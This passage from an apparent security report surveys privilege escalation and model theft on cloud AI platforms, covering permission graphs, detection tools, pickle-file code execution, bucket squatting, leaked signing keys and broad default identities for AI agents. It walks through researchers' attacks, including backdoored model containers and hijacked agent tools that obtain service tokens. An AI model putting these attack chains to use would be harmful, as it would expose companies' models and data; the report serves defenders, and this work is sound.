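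After the last change, the analyst can still train on transcripts, but Trainer can no longer continue from an earlier adapter, and somebody else has to start the release of finished models. Removing the edge from the analyst to Trainer would also end the escalation, but then the analyst could not train anything.

A similar chain led to the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, model it with three identities. The attacker controlled a cloud machine, the machine's role could take on a second role, and that role could read the stored data.

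### Why a list of permissions misses these paths

An auditor who reads the analyst's list of permissions will find that the analyst can read transcripts and create training jobs, neither of which looks like access to a model. The bucket's list doesn't help much either, because the analyst isn't on it. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026), a collection of deliberately vulnerable Amazon cloud accounts for practice, includes a chain in which only one role has direct access to a bucket, but three other identities can reach it by taking on one role after another.

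Even a single step can be hard to spot. If one policy lets a user pass a role and another lets the same user start a machine, the user can run code under that role. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, an assessment of detection tools, warns that tools miss this case if they examine one policy at a time.

AWS also combines several layers of rules when it decides whether to allow a request, including identity policies, resource policies, organisation-wide limits and session limits. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on AWS permissions, argues that nobody can accurately determine an identity's effective permissions without considering all the layers together.

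A list can also make harmless permissions look dangerous. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of the permission to change a function's code, which the attacker used in the intrusion above. That permission is useless for escalation if the account has no functions, if its functions have no roles, or if the changed function never runs.

Edges therefore appear and disappear as people create and delete resources. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, tracked the permissions of service identities in a large organisation's Microsoft Azure environment over time and found persistent escalation patterns that a one-time check does not reveal.

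### What no program can decide

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every access-control system, whether anyone could escalate their privileges.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the subject's rights to that object. If certain rights are in certain cells, a command can change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A starting table is unsafe for a right, such as "read", if some sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not contain it.

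By this definition, an owner who shares a file with a colleague makes the system unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the table before asking whether the system is safe, so that the answer covers only what the remaining subjects can do.

The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square. A subject's right over itself represents the symbol in its square, and an extra right marks the machine's position and state. Each command performs one move, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so no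 algorithm can decide safety for every access-control system.

Harrison and colleagues stressed that the theorem does not rule out useful answers about particular systems. They gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command makes only one change, but considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Safety is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, although the calculation may take far too long. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system for which a program can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in Matt Bishop's computer security textbook.

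The insurer's graph is easy to search because its identities and edges are fixed. A program can start at the analyst, mark every identity it reaches and stop when it finds no more. This takes a fraction of a second even for thousands of identities. In practice, users may be able to change the graph. If the analyst could edit access policies, a search of the existing edges would miss any edges the analyst could add. Good tools therefore have to treat the ability to change permissions as a way of gaining them.

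### How well automated tools find the paths

Hu and Khurshid tried to list every way of gaining permissions on Amazon's cloud. They reviewed more than 14,000 operations and grouped the relevant ones into 219 templates. Some operations give an identity new permissions directly or make it a member of a group that already has them. Others work through an intermediary service, by running code under another identity, or by creating or resetting that identity's credentials. Intermediary services account for 149 of the templates.

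Their program, TAC, spreads permissions along all the active links until nothing changes. It then looks for links that the attacker's permissions could activate, adds them and spreads the permissions again. The calculation always ends because there are finitely many permissions and the sets never shrink. In the tests, TAC finished within 40 seconds on the largest real configuration, which had 251 entities and almost 28,000 connections between them.

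The researchers compared TAC with three publicly available tools. The table shows the share of escalation paths that each tool missed.

| Tool | 500 synthetic cases | 31 public cases | 2 real company configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

PMapper follows chains of users and roles but ignores escalation by running code. Pacu and Cloudsplaining each check only for a short list of known patterns. Both real configurations contained a path of at least five steps that none of the three tools could follow.

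TAC's perfect score is limited evidence of how well it detects escalation routes. Two real configurations are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a language model wrote the synthetic cases using much of the same documentation and attack research as the templates. If those sources omit an escalation route, both the tool and the test could omit it too.

Every test case also contained an escalation path, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Hu and Khurshid argue that TAC produces none, because it reports a path only if each step is a documented action whose conditions hold. This rules out nonexistent paths, but TAC could still report a path the owner intended. The insurer's administrator, for instance, can act as Publisher by design. The configuration records only what each identity can do, so someone who knows the company still has to supply I(u).

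An older detector, by Shevrin and Margalit, also handles multi-step chains. According to Hu and Khurshid, it describes individual Amazon actions as logical formulas and searches sequences of them up to a set length. Hu and Khurshid could not test it because its code was not public. They object mainly that the number of possible states grows too quickly for this kind of search, and that somebody has to write a formula for each action.

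Customers may not want to show outside auditors their whole configuration. A second version of TAC works from part of it and asks the customer whether particular identities have particular permissions, though the customer can refuse to answer. With a limit of 100 questions, this version missed 27% of the synthetic cases, about the same as Cloudsplaining with access to the full configuration.

Catalogues of known paths are growing too. In 2021 a researcher tested four open-source tools on 31 paths, and each tool found between 14 and 22. By December 2025 Datadog Security Labs had documented 65 paths, and the open-source tools it evaluated all missed the same 27. Amazon keeps adding services, and some of the tools are no longer maintained.

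AI is speeding up the search for privilege escalation paths. *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, 2026) reports using language models to find more than a dozen new ones. The models also produced paths that do not work, so Art tests each path before publishing it. Attackers can run the same kind of search without publishing the results.

Permissions that could form part of such paths are common. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined real applications on Amazon's Lambda service, which runs functions on request, and found that 18.8% had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker escalate privileges. An attacker may not be able to use all of these permissions, since the rest of the path may be missing.

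Most of this testing covers Amazon's cloud, while most published research on AI platforms covers Google's. Google has a tool that flags roles allowing a service account in one project to impersonate an account in another. It would not flag the insurer's analyst if all five identities were in the same project. Hu and Khurshid expect their method to work on Google Cloud and Azure once someone writes templates for those platforms, but they have tested it only on AWS.

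## Uploaded jobs and models as programs with an identity

A company that trains or deploys a model on a managed platform gives the provider a program to run. A custom training job is code that the customer wrote. A deployed model is a container whose software loads the weights and answers prompts, and customers can supply that software too. The platform runs the program on its own machines under a service identity, so anyone who can submit a job or a model can use that identity.

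According to Google Cloud, training code on its platform automatically receives the credentials of its service identity. An attacker's code receives them in the same way. In a permission graph like the insurer's, this is the edge from the analyst to the identity that runs training jobs.

### A custom job that could read the project's data

In November 2024, Unit 42 published two findings about Vertex AI under the name ModeLeak. In one, the researchers started with only the permission to create custom jobs. They submitted a job whose container included a backdoor, which gave them remote control of the container once the job started. The container ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, and the researchers obtained that agent's credentials from the metadata service.

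The agent could list, read and export data from storage buckets and BigQuery datasets that the researchers should not have been able to open. It could also create, delete and write to buckets, and list all the service accounts in the project. Its permissions included issuing access tokens for service accounts, which might have let the researchers act as those accounts, though Unit 42 did not report trying that. If a company kept its fine-tuned models in one of those buckets, an employee whose job was only to start training runs could have copied them.

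The researchers also found a setup script with details of Google's internal software repositories. They used these details to download container images that their original account had no permission to read. They could not work out how serious this was, because Google grants access to a whole repository at a time.

### A poisoned model that exposed the others

In the other ModeLeak finding, an attacker publishes a poisoned model in a public repository, and a data scientist at the target company unwittingly imports and deploys it. The attacker needs no permissions at the company because the data scientist's permission to deploy models is enough.

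To test this, Unit 42 exported an ordinary model and replaced the container image specified in its files with one that gave the researchers remote control. They then uploaded the altered model to the registry and deployed it to an endpoint.

The container ran in a tenant project under a service account for online prediction with read-only access. The researchers tried to create, delete and change resources in the project's clusters (groups of machines that run containers), and failed every time. But read access let them see the containers of other deployments, including some that other teams had made in the same project, and download their images.

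The researchers then copied every deployed model's files, including the adapters that customers could not export, from the tenant project's storage buckets. They traced the files to particular models by matching ID numbers in the bucket paths to entries in the customer project's registry.

Unit 42 ran the test in its own test project and deployed the poisoned model itself, so it did not learn whether a real data scientist would be tricked into deploying one or whether a real security team would notice. The researchers did not report reaching another customer's models or taking the provider's base model, which the adapters need.

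Google fixed both issues before Unit 42 published its findings, but Unit 42 did not describe the fixes. Google Cloud still runs custom jobs under the Custom Code Service Agent by default, so the fixes do not seem to have changed that default.

### Where each chain could have been broken

Both attacks depended on several conditions holding at once.

| Attack | Link in the chain | Change that removes it | Who can make the change |
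|---|---|---|---|
| Custom job | A user with few permissions can create jobs | Let fewer people create them | Customer |
| Custom job | The job runs as an agent that can read the whole project's storage | Attach an account that can read only the buckets the job needs | Customer |
| Custom job | Finished models are in the same project as the job | Keep them in a project the agent can't read | Customer |
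| Poisoned model | An employee can deploy a model that nobody has checked | Require a review before deployment | Customer |
| Poisoned model | Experimental and production models share a project | Use separate projects | Customer |
| Poisoned model | The prediction account can read other deployments' files | Limit it to the files of the model it serves | Google |

The table leaves out the job's ability to obtain a token, because legitimate training code needs credentials too. Replacing the default identity is the most direct way to break the custom-job chain, since people can still create jobs. But Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service, so a large team would have to share accounts between jobs or split its work across several projects.

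Customers can also replace a deployed model's default account, but a data scientist who doesn't suspect a downloaded model has little reason to do this unless the company requires it.

Unit 42 recommended that very few people have permission to deploy models in a project with sensitive or production models. It also advised companies to separate test environments from production and to check every model before deployment. With separate projects, a poisoned model that the check missed in a test project could copy only the other test models, provided its identity had no access to production.

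Only Google could restrict the default prediction account. Google tells customers not to rely on any permission beyond reading the model's own files. Code that uses other permissions might break, but Google doesn't promise that the account lacks them.

### Model files that run code when loaded

Unit 42 put its code in the model's container. With some model formats, an attacker can put code in the file of weights itself.

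Python, the programming language of most machine learning, includes a module called pickle for saving objects to files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter carries them out when somebody loads the file. For a simple model, the instructions might amount to these:

1. Put these numbers in memory.
2. Find the function that arranges numbers into a matrix.
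3. Call that function on the numbers and keep the result.

Pickle can save almost any Python object because the file can name whichever function is needed to rebuild it. But an attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs commands on the machine. The interpreter then runs the attacker's code during loading, before other software can check whether the result is a valid model.

Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained pickle files, and 21% had models only in that format. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

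The download figure overstates the exposure. About 1.7 billion of those monthly downloads came from repositories that also offered a safer format, and users may have loaded that version. The remaining 400 million or so came from repositories with only pickle models.

Kellas and colleagues note that attackers have uploaded malicious pickle files to Hugging Face, including some that steal credentials or give remote control of the victim's machine. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found around 45,000 repositories on five platforms that run arbitrary code during loading. Many may be harmless, but a user who loads any of these models has to trust its publisher as much as the publisher of any other program.

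One defence is to scan models for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One model used functions missing from the scanners' lists, and the other called listed functions indirectly.

Another defence is a loader that permits only the functions on a list of safe ones. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now does this by default. The researchers found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models (15.4%) contained at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their users can load such models, which may leave the people who most need protection from unusual files without it.

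PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, examines the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions that library's models legitimately need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in the test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 benign ones. This is better than a single list for every library, but users would still need another way to load the remaining fifth. An attacker could also try to do damage by combining permitted functions.

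### Pickle in the Middle

In June 2026, Hadad showed how an outsider could replace a company's model while the company was uploading it to Vertex AI. The attack could work even against a company that avoided poisoned downloads by training all its own models.

The flaw was in Google's software development kit (SDK) for Python, the library that customers' programs use to send requests to the platform. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a staging bucket, the SDK generated a name from the project's ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker who predicted the name could create the bucket first in their own project, a technique called bucket squatting. The SDK checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it would upload the customer's model to the attacker's bucket.

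At that point the attacker already had a copy of the model. No code had run on Google's servers and nobody had escalated privileges, because the customer's own identity had written the file to the wrong bucket. If the file held a fully fine-tuned copy of an open model, the attacker had the complete product. Hadad's report concentrates on the later steps, but a thief who wanted only that model would not have needed them.

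Hadad replaced the uploaded file with a malicious pickle file before the platform read it. When the customer deployed the model, the file's code ran in the serving container and sent out an access token for the online-prediction account, the same account Unit 42 had reached in ModeLeak. The token had the broadest scope in Google Cloud and let Hadad read model files from other deployments in the tenant project, including a complete model with trained weights. Hadad could also see the names of all the BigQuery datasets and tables in the customer's project, and who could use the datasets.

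More than a year after ModeLeak, the prediction account could still read other deployments' models, at least in Unit 42's test environment. Hadad doesn't explain how this fits with Google's earlier fixes. Google may have blocked the route through the clusters without restricting the account's access to storage, or it may have restored that access later. The fixes Hadad describes for the new flaw change only the SDK and do not affect what the account can read.

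The attack worked only if the customer had not named a staging bucket and the default bucket did not already exist in that region. New projects and projects that had just begun using the platform in another region were therefore more exposed than established ones. The attacker also needed the customer's project ID, which is often public, but no credentials or access to the project.

Hadad found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the SDK, the latest at the time, and reported it to Google on March 5, 2026. Google added a random value to the bucket name in version 1.144.0, on March 31, and an ownership check in version 1.148.0, on April 15. Customers need the later version to get both protections. Because the faulty code is in a library that customers install, The Hacker News (2026) advises them to check the version everywhere it runs, including notebooks and automated training pipelines.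 The Hacker News also reports that Unit 42 saw no attacks that used the flaw.

Google had fixed a similar problem shortly before. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a bucket-squatting flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, listed as CVE-2026-2473 in the public catalogue of software flaws, that could let an outsider steal or poison models and run code. The flaw affected versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. Hadad found the new flaw in versions released after that fix, so Google had corrected the error in one feature but left a similar one in another.

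The bulletins do not include Pickle in the Middle, and The Hacker News found no CVE for it in June. A company that updates its libraries only in response to such notices could have kept using a vulnerable version.

Hadad used a language model to search the SDK's code for places where a customer's input or project name determined which resource the SDK created. This greatly sped up analysis that once took days. The code is public, so attackers can search it too.

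### Forged and unchecked signatures on SageMaker

An attacker who can write to a company's own bucket can change the model files there without squatting on another bucket. To prevent this, Amazon's SageMaker SDK checked that a model file had not changed since the customer prepared it. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), a security bulletin from May 14, describes two ways around the check.

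The SDK used an HMAC, a short code that a program computes from a file m and a secret key k. Before loading the file, the software recomputes HMAC(k, m) and compares it with the stored code. If someone has changed even one character of m, the two will not match. But the same key creates and checks the codes, so anyone who learns k can produce a valid code for any file.

In CVE-2026-8596, the SDK stored the key k in the settings of the serving container. Three kinds of request to describe a model or its configuration returned those settings, including the key in plaintext. An attacker with permission to make such a request and to write to the model's storage location could replace the model, compute a valid authentication code for the replacement and run their own code in the serving container.

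An attacker with permission to write to the model's storage location could exploit CVE-2026-8597 without the key. The component that loads models for Triton, NVIDIA's model-serving software, opened pickle files without checking them.

Both flaws affected versions 2.199.0 to 2.257.1 and 3.0.0 to 3.7.1. AWS fixed them in 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 and told customers to rebuild models they had made with the older versions, because the key could still be in those models' settings.

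Unlike Pickle in the Middle, these attacks required an identity that already had some access to the victim's account. AWS describes the result as running code in the serving container and does not mention theft. The damage depends on the container's execution role. If that role can read other models' buckets, an identity that can write one model file can indirectly read the other models. A permission graph should therefore include an edge from every identity that can write to a model's storage location to the role that loads the model.

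AWS dealt with exposed signing keys three times in 2026. *CVE-2026-1777 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the February case, and AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) describes the September one.

| Published | Flaw | Where the protection failed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | CVE-2026-1777 | Descriptions of training jobs included the key | 2.256.0 and 3.2.0 |
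| May 14 | CVE-2026-8596 | Descriptions of models and their configurations included the key | 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 |
| May 14 | CVE-2026-8597 | The Triton component did not check files | 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 |
| September 1 | CVE-2026-83551 | Descriptions of pipelines included a key | 2.256.0 and 3.11.0 |

A customer who installed the February fix could still have exposed the model-signing key through the other descriptions until May. Administrators can easily overlook such descriptions because they often treat permission to view a configuration as harmless.

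The September fix for version 3 addresses the underlying weakness by replacing the shared key with a private key that creates signatures and a public key that checks them. The private key stays on the customer's machine. The platform stores only the public key, so an attacker who reads it can check signatures but can't forge them.

### Formats that hold only data

Several of these attacks would have failed if the software had refused to load pickle files. The best-known alternative, safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of them, and has no instruction for calling a function. As Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains, a file begins with a header of at most 100 MB that describes each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory.

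Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside security audit of the safetensors library. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. They did find missing checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face.

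To run a model, a program needs the model's weights and settings such as the number and type of layers. It may read the settings from a separate file or from the header of the weights file. In January 2026, Unit 42 reported flaws in three libraries that let attackers hide code in those settings. NVIDIA published one of the libraries, Salesforce published another, and Apple and a Swiss university published the third together. Two of the three worked exclusively with safetensors.

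All three libraries passed the settings to a tool called Hydra, which creates whatever type of object the settings name. The libraries' developers had apparently overlooked that Hydra also accepts the name of any function and will call it. An attacker could thus do much the same as with pickle, using a file people considered safe. The developers fixed the flaws by restricting which names their libraries accept. Unit 42 had found no attacks using the flaws as of December 2025.

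The same kind of error may exist elsewhere. Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use. Almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way, though this alone doesn't make them vulnerable. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found flaws in the "safe mode" of Keras, another machine-learning library, and warns against assuming that data-based formats are inherently secure.

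Converting old models also takes work. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that developers have run into loading errors and changes in model performance after switching to safetensors. Publishers often keep the pickle version beside the new one so that older software can still load the model. A company gets the full benefit of safetensors only if its loader refuses pickle files, since an attacker who replaces a model can choose the replacement's format.

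A data-only format also doesn't verify that the weights are the right ones. An attacker could replace a model with another valid safetensors file whose weights produce harmful or incorrect answers.

### Signed models

A digital signature can reveal that kind of replacement. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign a model, which usually consists of several files.

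For each file fᵢ, the publisher computes a hash hᵢ = H(fᵢ), a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The publisher lists all the files and their hashes in a manifest M and signs M with a private key, producing a signature σ. The recipient checks σ with the matching public key, then rehashes each file and compares the results with M. Changing a file causes a mismatch, and changing the manifest to hide this makes the signature invalid.

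Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing standard, says it has helped build signing into Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site.

A model's signature protects users only if they check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still a manual task. The closest automatic system it found checks models only for workloads with a particular label, which someone has to remember to add.

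The timing of the check matters too. In Pickle in the Middle, the attacker replaced the file after it left the customer's computer and before the platform read it, so a customer who verified the signature just before uploading would have found nothing wrong. CoSAI recommends checking a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again immediately before loading it into memory. On a managed platform, the second check has to happen in the serving container.

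A signature must also cover everything that affects how the model runs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing some files, such as the weights, but not the templates and metadata that developers often edit later. An attack through the unsigned files still worked. Signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this. Unit 42 also found code hidden in settings files, so the signature should cover those too.

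A complete and valid signature identifies who signed a model and shows that nobody has changed the signed files since. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a malicious publisher can validly sign a poisoned model. Companies therefore need a list of publishers they trust. CoSAI suggests that a company's policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files.

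Someone who steals a publisher's private key can sign malicious models as that publisher. CoSAI describes short-lived signing certificates as an emerging way to reduce this risk. An attacker who controls the publisher's build system while it is signing models could still obtain a valid signature.

CoSAI also lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, which seems optimistic. The standard it recommends puts the signature in a separate file, so a thief can copy only the weights and the model will run just as well. The publisher might later use a dated signature as evidence of having had the model first, but it would not have prevented the theft.

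### What the remedies would have stopped

Google's ownership check is narrower than either of the other remedies. It stops the SDK from uploading a model to a stranger's bucket, but it can't help if the attacker has permission to write to the intended bucket, as in the SageMaker attacks. Customers with an old version of the SDK don't have the check, but they can avoid the vulnerable default by naming a bucket they own.

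The table below assumes that the loader accepts only the data-only format, and that the serving container verifies signatures on the complete model immediately before loading it.

| Attack | Data-only format | Signed model | Ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModeLeak: custom job | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| ModeLeak: poisoned model | No effect, because the code was in the container | Stops it if the platform also verifies the container image and accepts only trusted publishers | No effect |
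| Pickle in the Middle: copying the uploaded model | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Pickle in the Middle: running code | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| CVE-2026-8596 | Stops it | Stops it if the attacker can't obtain the signing key | No effect |
| CVE-2026-8597 | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |

For the poisoned model, the signature check would have to run outside the model's container, before the platform starts the container, because an attacker who controls the container also controls any check that runs inside it.

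None of the three remedies affects the custom job. Its creator had permission to run code, so the platform had no forged file or misdirected upload to detect. The service agent's permissions alone determined which models that code could read.

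## Default identities with broad permissions, and whether they are defects

An employee who submits a custom training job at least has permission to run code. On all three big AI platforms, researchers have reached similarly powerful identities from weaker starting points, twice from a role that was supposed to be read-only. The providers rarely denied that the access was real, but they disagreed with the researchers about whether it was a mistake. The distinction matters because a provider fixes its own mistakes but leaves customers to find and change any setting it considers correct.

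### A read-only role that gave full control

Ray is an open-source library for spreading a computation across many machines. Google's managed version, Ray on Vertex AI, provides a cluster in which one machine, the head node, coordinates the rest. By default, the head node runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, the identity that Unit 42 took over with a custom job in ModeLeak.

In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson reported that they could reach this identity from Vertex AI Viewer, a predefined read-only role that lets its holder list a project's clusters and see their details. Through Google's console, the holder could also open an interactive session on the head node with root privileges, which give complete control of the machine. From there the holder could obtain the service agent's token.

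The token's limited scope stopped the researchers from issuing tokens or signing data on behalf of other identities. They could still read and write BigQuery data, logs and storage buckets.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example gives an outside auditor the Viewer role to check which training jobs ran. The auditor's own permissions don't allow reading stored files. But if the insurer has a Ray cluster in that project, the auditor has an edge to the Custom Code Service Agent and can read the adapters and finished models in the project's buckets. If the insurer shuts the cluster down, the edge disappears, although nobody's permissions have changed.

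Shparaga and Hasson showed that the token could read storage, but they did not report copying any model files. Whether a thief would find a model there depends on where the customer keeps its models.

### AI agents that could read every bucket

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to look something up or take an action. Google's Agent Engine runs customers' AI agents, by default under an identity called the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. (The "service agent" is the identity, and the AI agent is the program that runs under it.)

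Shparaga and Hasson started with permission to update an AI agent. The agent's tools can contain any Python code, so they added their own code to a currency-conversion tool. When somebody next used the tool, the code obtained the service agent's token, which let them read chat sessions, the AI agents' stored memories and the project's storage buckets. An update normally passes through a storage bucket, but the researchers found that a public bucket in anyone's account worked, so an attacker would need no storage permissions in the victim's project.

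Unit 42's *Double Agents* is separate work despite the similar name. The disclosure dates from March 31, 2026, according to the OECD's AI incident monitor entry *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). Unit 42 deployed its own AI agent with a tool that revealed the credentials of the same Reasoning Engine Service Agent. The credentials gave unrestricted read access to the data in every storage bucket in the customer project.

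The credentials also gave Unit 42 access to some resources on Google's side. Unit 42 downloaded private container images that an ordinary customer identity could not access, and found the names of others it had not known about. In the tenant project that hosted the AI agent, it could read the deployment files, including a pickle file of the agent's code. One of those files named another restricted bucket, which the credentials could not access. Google told the researchers that other controls prevent the service agent from changing production images, so an attacker could not use this route to poison other customers' AI agents.

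The customer's buckets matter most to a model thief, who could have accessed any fine-tuned copy of an open model stored there before upload. Unit 42 did not report finding any models in the tenant project, so its finding doesn't extend to the adapters that Google stores itself and does not let customers export.

The token's scopes on Agent Engine were very broad, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. An AI agent could use these scopes only if its identity also had permission to open the company's mail or documents, which Google does not grant by default. The identity's role therefore limited the excessive scopes, whereas on Ray a narrow scope had limited an excessive role.

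Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and service agents the platform uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account.

### Amazon's automatically created roles

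When a customer first uses certain Amazon services, AWS creates or recommends a default role. *Shadow Roles*, by the cloud security company Aqua Security, examined these defaults. SageMaker's quick setup created an execution role that could list, read and write files in any storage bucket in the account. Unlike the ready-made SageMaker policy, this role gave as much access to a bucket called "legal-models" as to one called "sagemaker-models".

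Anyone who could open a notebook under that role could therefore have copied every model in the account's buckets. Aqua Security focused more on the role's permission to write to buckets. Other AWS services keep scripts and templates in storage buckets that often have predictable names, so an identity that can write to every bucket can change what those services do.

To demonstrate this, the researchers made a malicious model for Hugging Face and imported it into SageMaker. SageMaker automatically ran a script that came with the model. The script put a backdoor into the buckets of Glue, Amazon's data-preparation service, to capture credentials from later Glue jobs. A setting in Hugging Face's library that blocks downloaded code did not stop the script, because SageMaker's serving software ran it regardless. A data-only format such as safetensors would not have helped either, since the script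 is separate from the weights.

Aqua also described how someone who controls a Glue job could become an administrator by altering a template that a privileged employee later uses to create resources. It considered this more realistic for an insider, because gaining control of a Glue job usually requires fairly broad access already.

AWS narrowed SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup. It also restricted the default roles for Glue and for EMR, a data-processing service, and told affected customers by email that they needed to narrow their existing roles. AWS nonetheless described the services as "operating as expected", and in the next sentence of its statement said it had resolved the issue by modifying the default policies.

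Software from outside the cloud companies can also create default roles with broad permissions. Aqua found that Ray, when a customer runs it on AWS, creates a role with full access to storage. The Ray project had not replied to Aqua by publication.

Grzelak, of the security company Plerion, described a startup-code attack on SageMaker notebooks that takes over whatever role the notebook already has, so the damage depends on what that role can access. A narrow role might expose a single dataset, while one as broad as the role Aqua found would expose every model in the account.

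Grzelak was less sure than the other researchers that this was a vulnerability, and called it an "unfortunate side effect" of the platform's design. In 2016, Grzelak had found the same pattern on Amazon's ordinary virtual machines. Grzelak advised treating permission to change startup code as permission to run any code under the machine's role, and reported the SageMaker case to AWS but published before receiving an answer.

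### An agent toolkit for testing

Bedrock AgentCore is Amazon's service for running AI agents. AWS offers a starter toolkit that sets up an agent with its storage, container image and execution role. Unit 42 found that the automatically created role gave the new agent access to almost every resource of the same kind in the account, not just its own, and named the problem "Agent God Mode".

An attacker who took control of one AI agent could download the container images of all the others, and of unrelated programs too. The agent's role also allowed the attacker to read or alter any other agent's memory using the memory's identifier, which was in that agent's container image. The role could call any other agent and use any code interpreter, a tool that runs code under its own role. An attacker could therefore use an agent with no access to anything sensitive to reach one with much broader access.

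Unit 42 does not list model weights among the things it reached. A company that packs its weights into a container image would have exposed them, and an attacker might have found an interpreter whose role could read a model bucket. Both routes depend on choices the customer made elsewhere, so the evidence that this default exposes models is weaker than it is for SageMaker.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on November 17, 2025, and AWS clarified its position on January 28, 2026. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were "designed for development and testing purposes", and told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 reports no change to the role itself.

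### Azure Machine Learning and Azure AI Foundry

Azure Machine Learning keeps a workspace's notebooks and job files in a linked storage account, which is Azure's counterpart to a group of buckets. Anyone who can write to that account may be able to change code that the platform later runs under another identity.

Orca Security, a cloud security company, tested this in 2025 with a user whose only permissions were to read and write the storage account. The researchers changed a scheduled job's script. When the job next ran, their code had the permissions of the machine's managed identity (Azure's term for a service identity) and could read secrets from a key vault, a store for passwords and keys.

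The machine's single sign-on setting, which was on by default, also let the code act as the employee who had created the machine. In Orca's test, that employee was an Owner of the whole subscription, the area of Azure that a customer administers and pays for. The researchers used those powers to make their storage-only user an Owner as well.

The starting permission may already have been enough to steal the workspace's models. If they were in the linked storage account, the user could read them without escalating. The escalation mattered for models kept elsewhere in the subscription.

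Microsoft told Orca that the behaviour was intended, because it treats access to a workspace's storage account as equivalent to access to the workspace's machines. It still changed the service so that jobs now run from a snapshot of the code, and later edits to the stored script don't affect existing or scheduled jobs. Microsoft also promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version.

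*Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the security testing company NetSPI, describes a similar attack on notebooks. It also describes how someone with the read-only Reader role could obtain the keys to the workspace's storage account and use them to edit a notebook. The edited code would run the next time someone opened and ran the notebook. After NetSPI reported this, Microsoft promptly removed the Reader role's access to the keys. People with write permission on the workspace can still obtain them.

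Published research on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, is much scarcer and consists mostly of short official notices. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-32213* (2026) describes a flaw in Foundry's authorization checks that has the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-35435 Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, dated May 7, 2026, gives another Foundry flaw a score of 8.6. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-45499 Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* covers a flaw in a related service.

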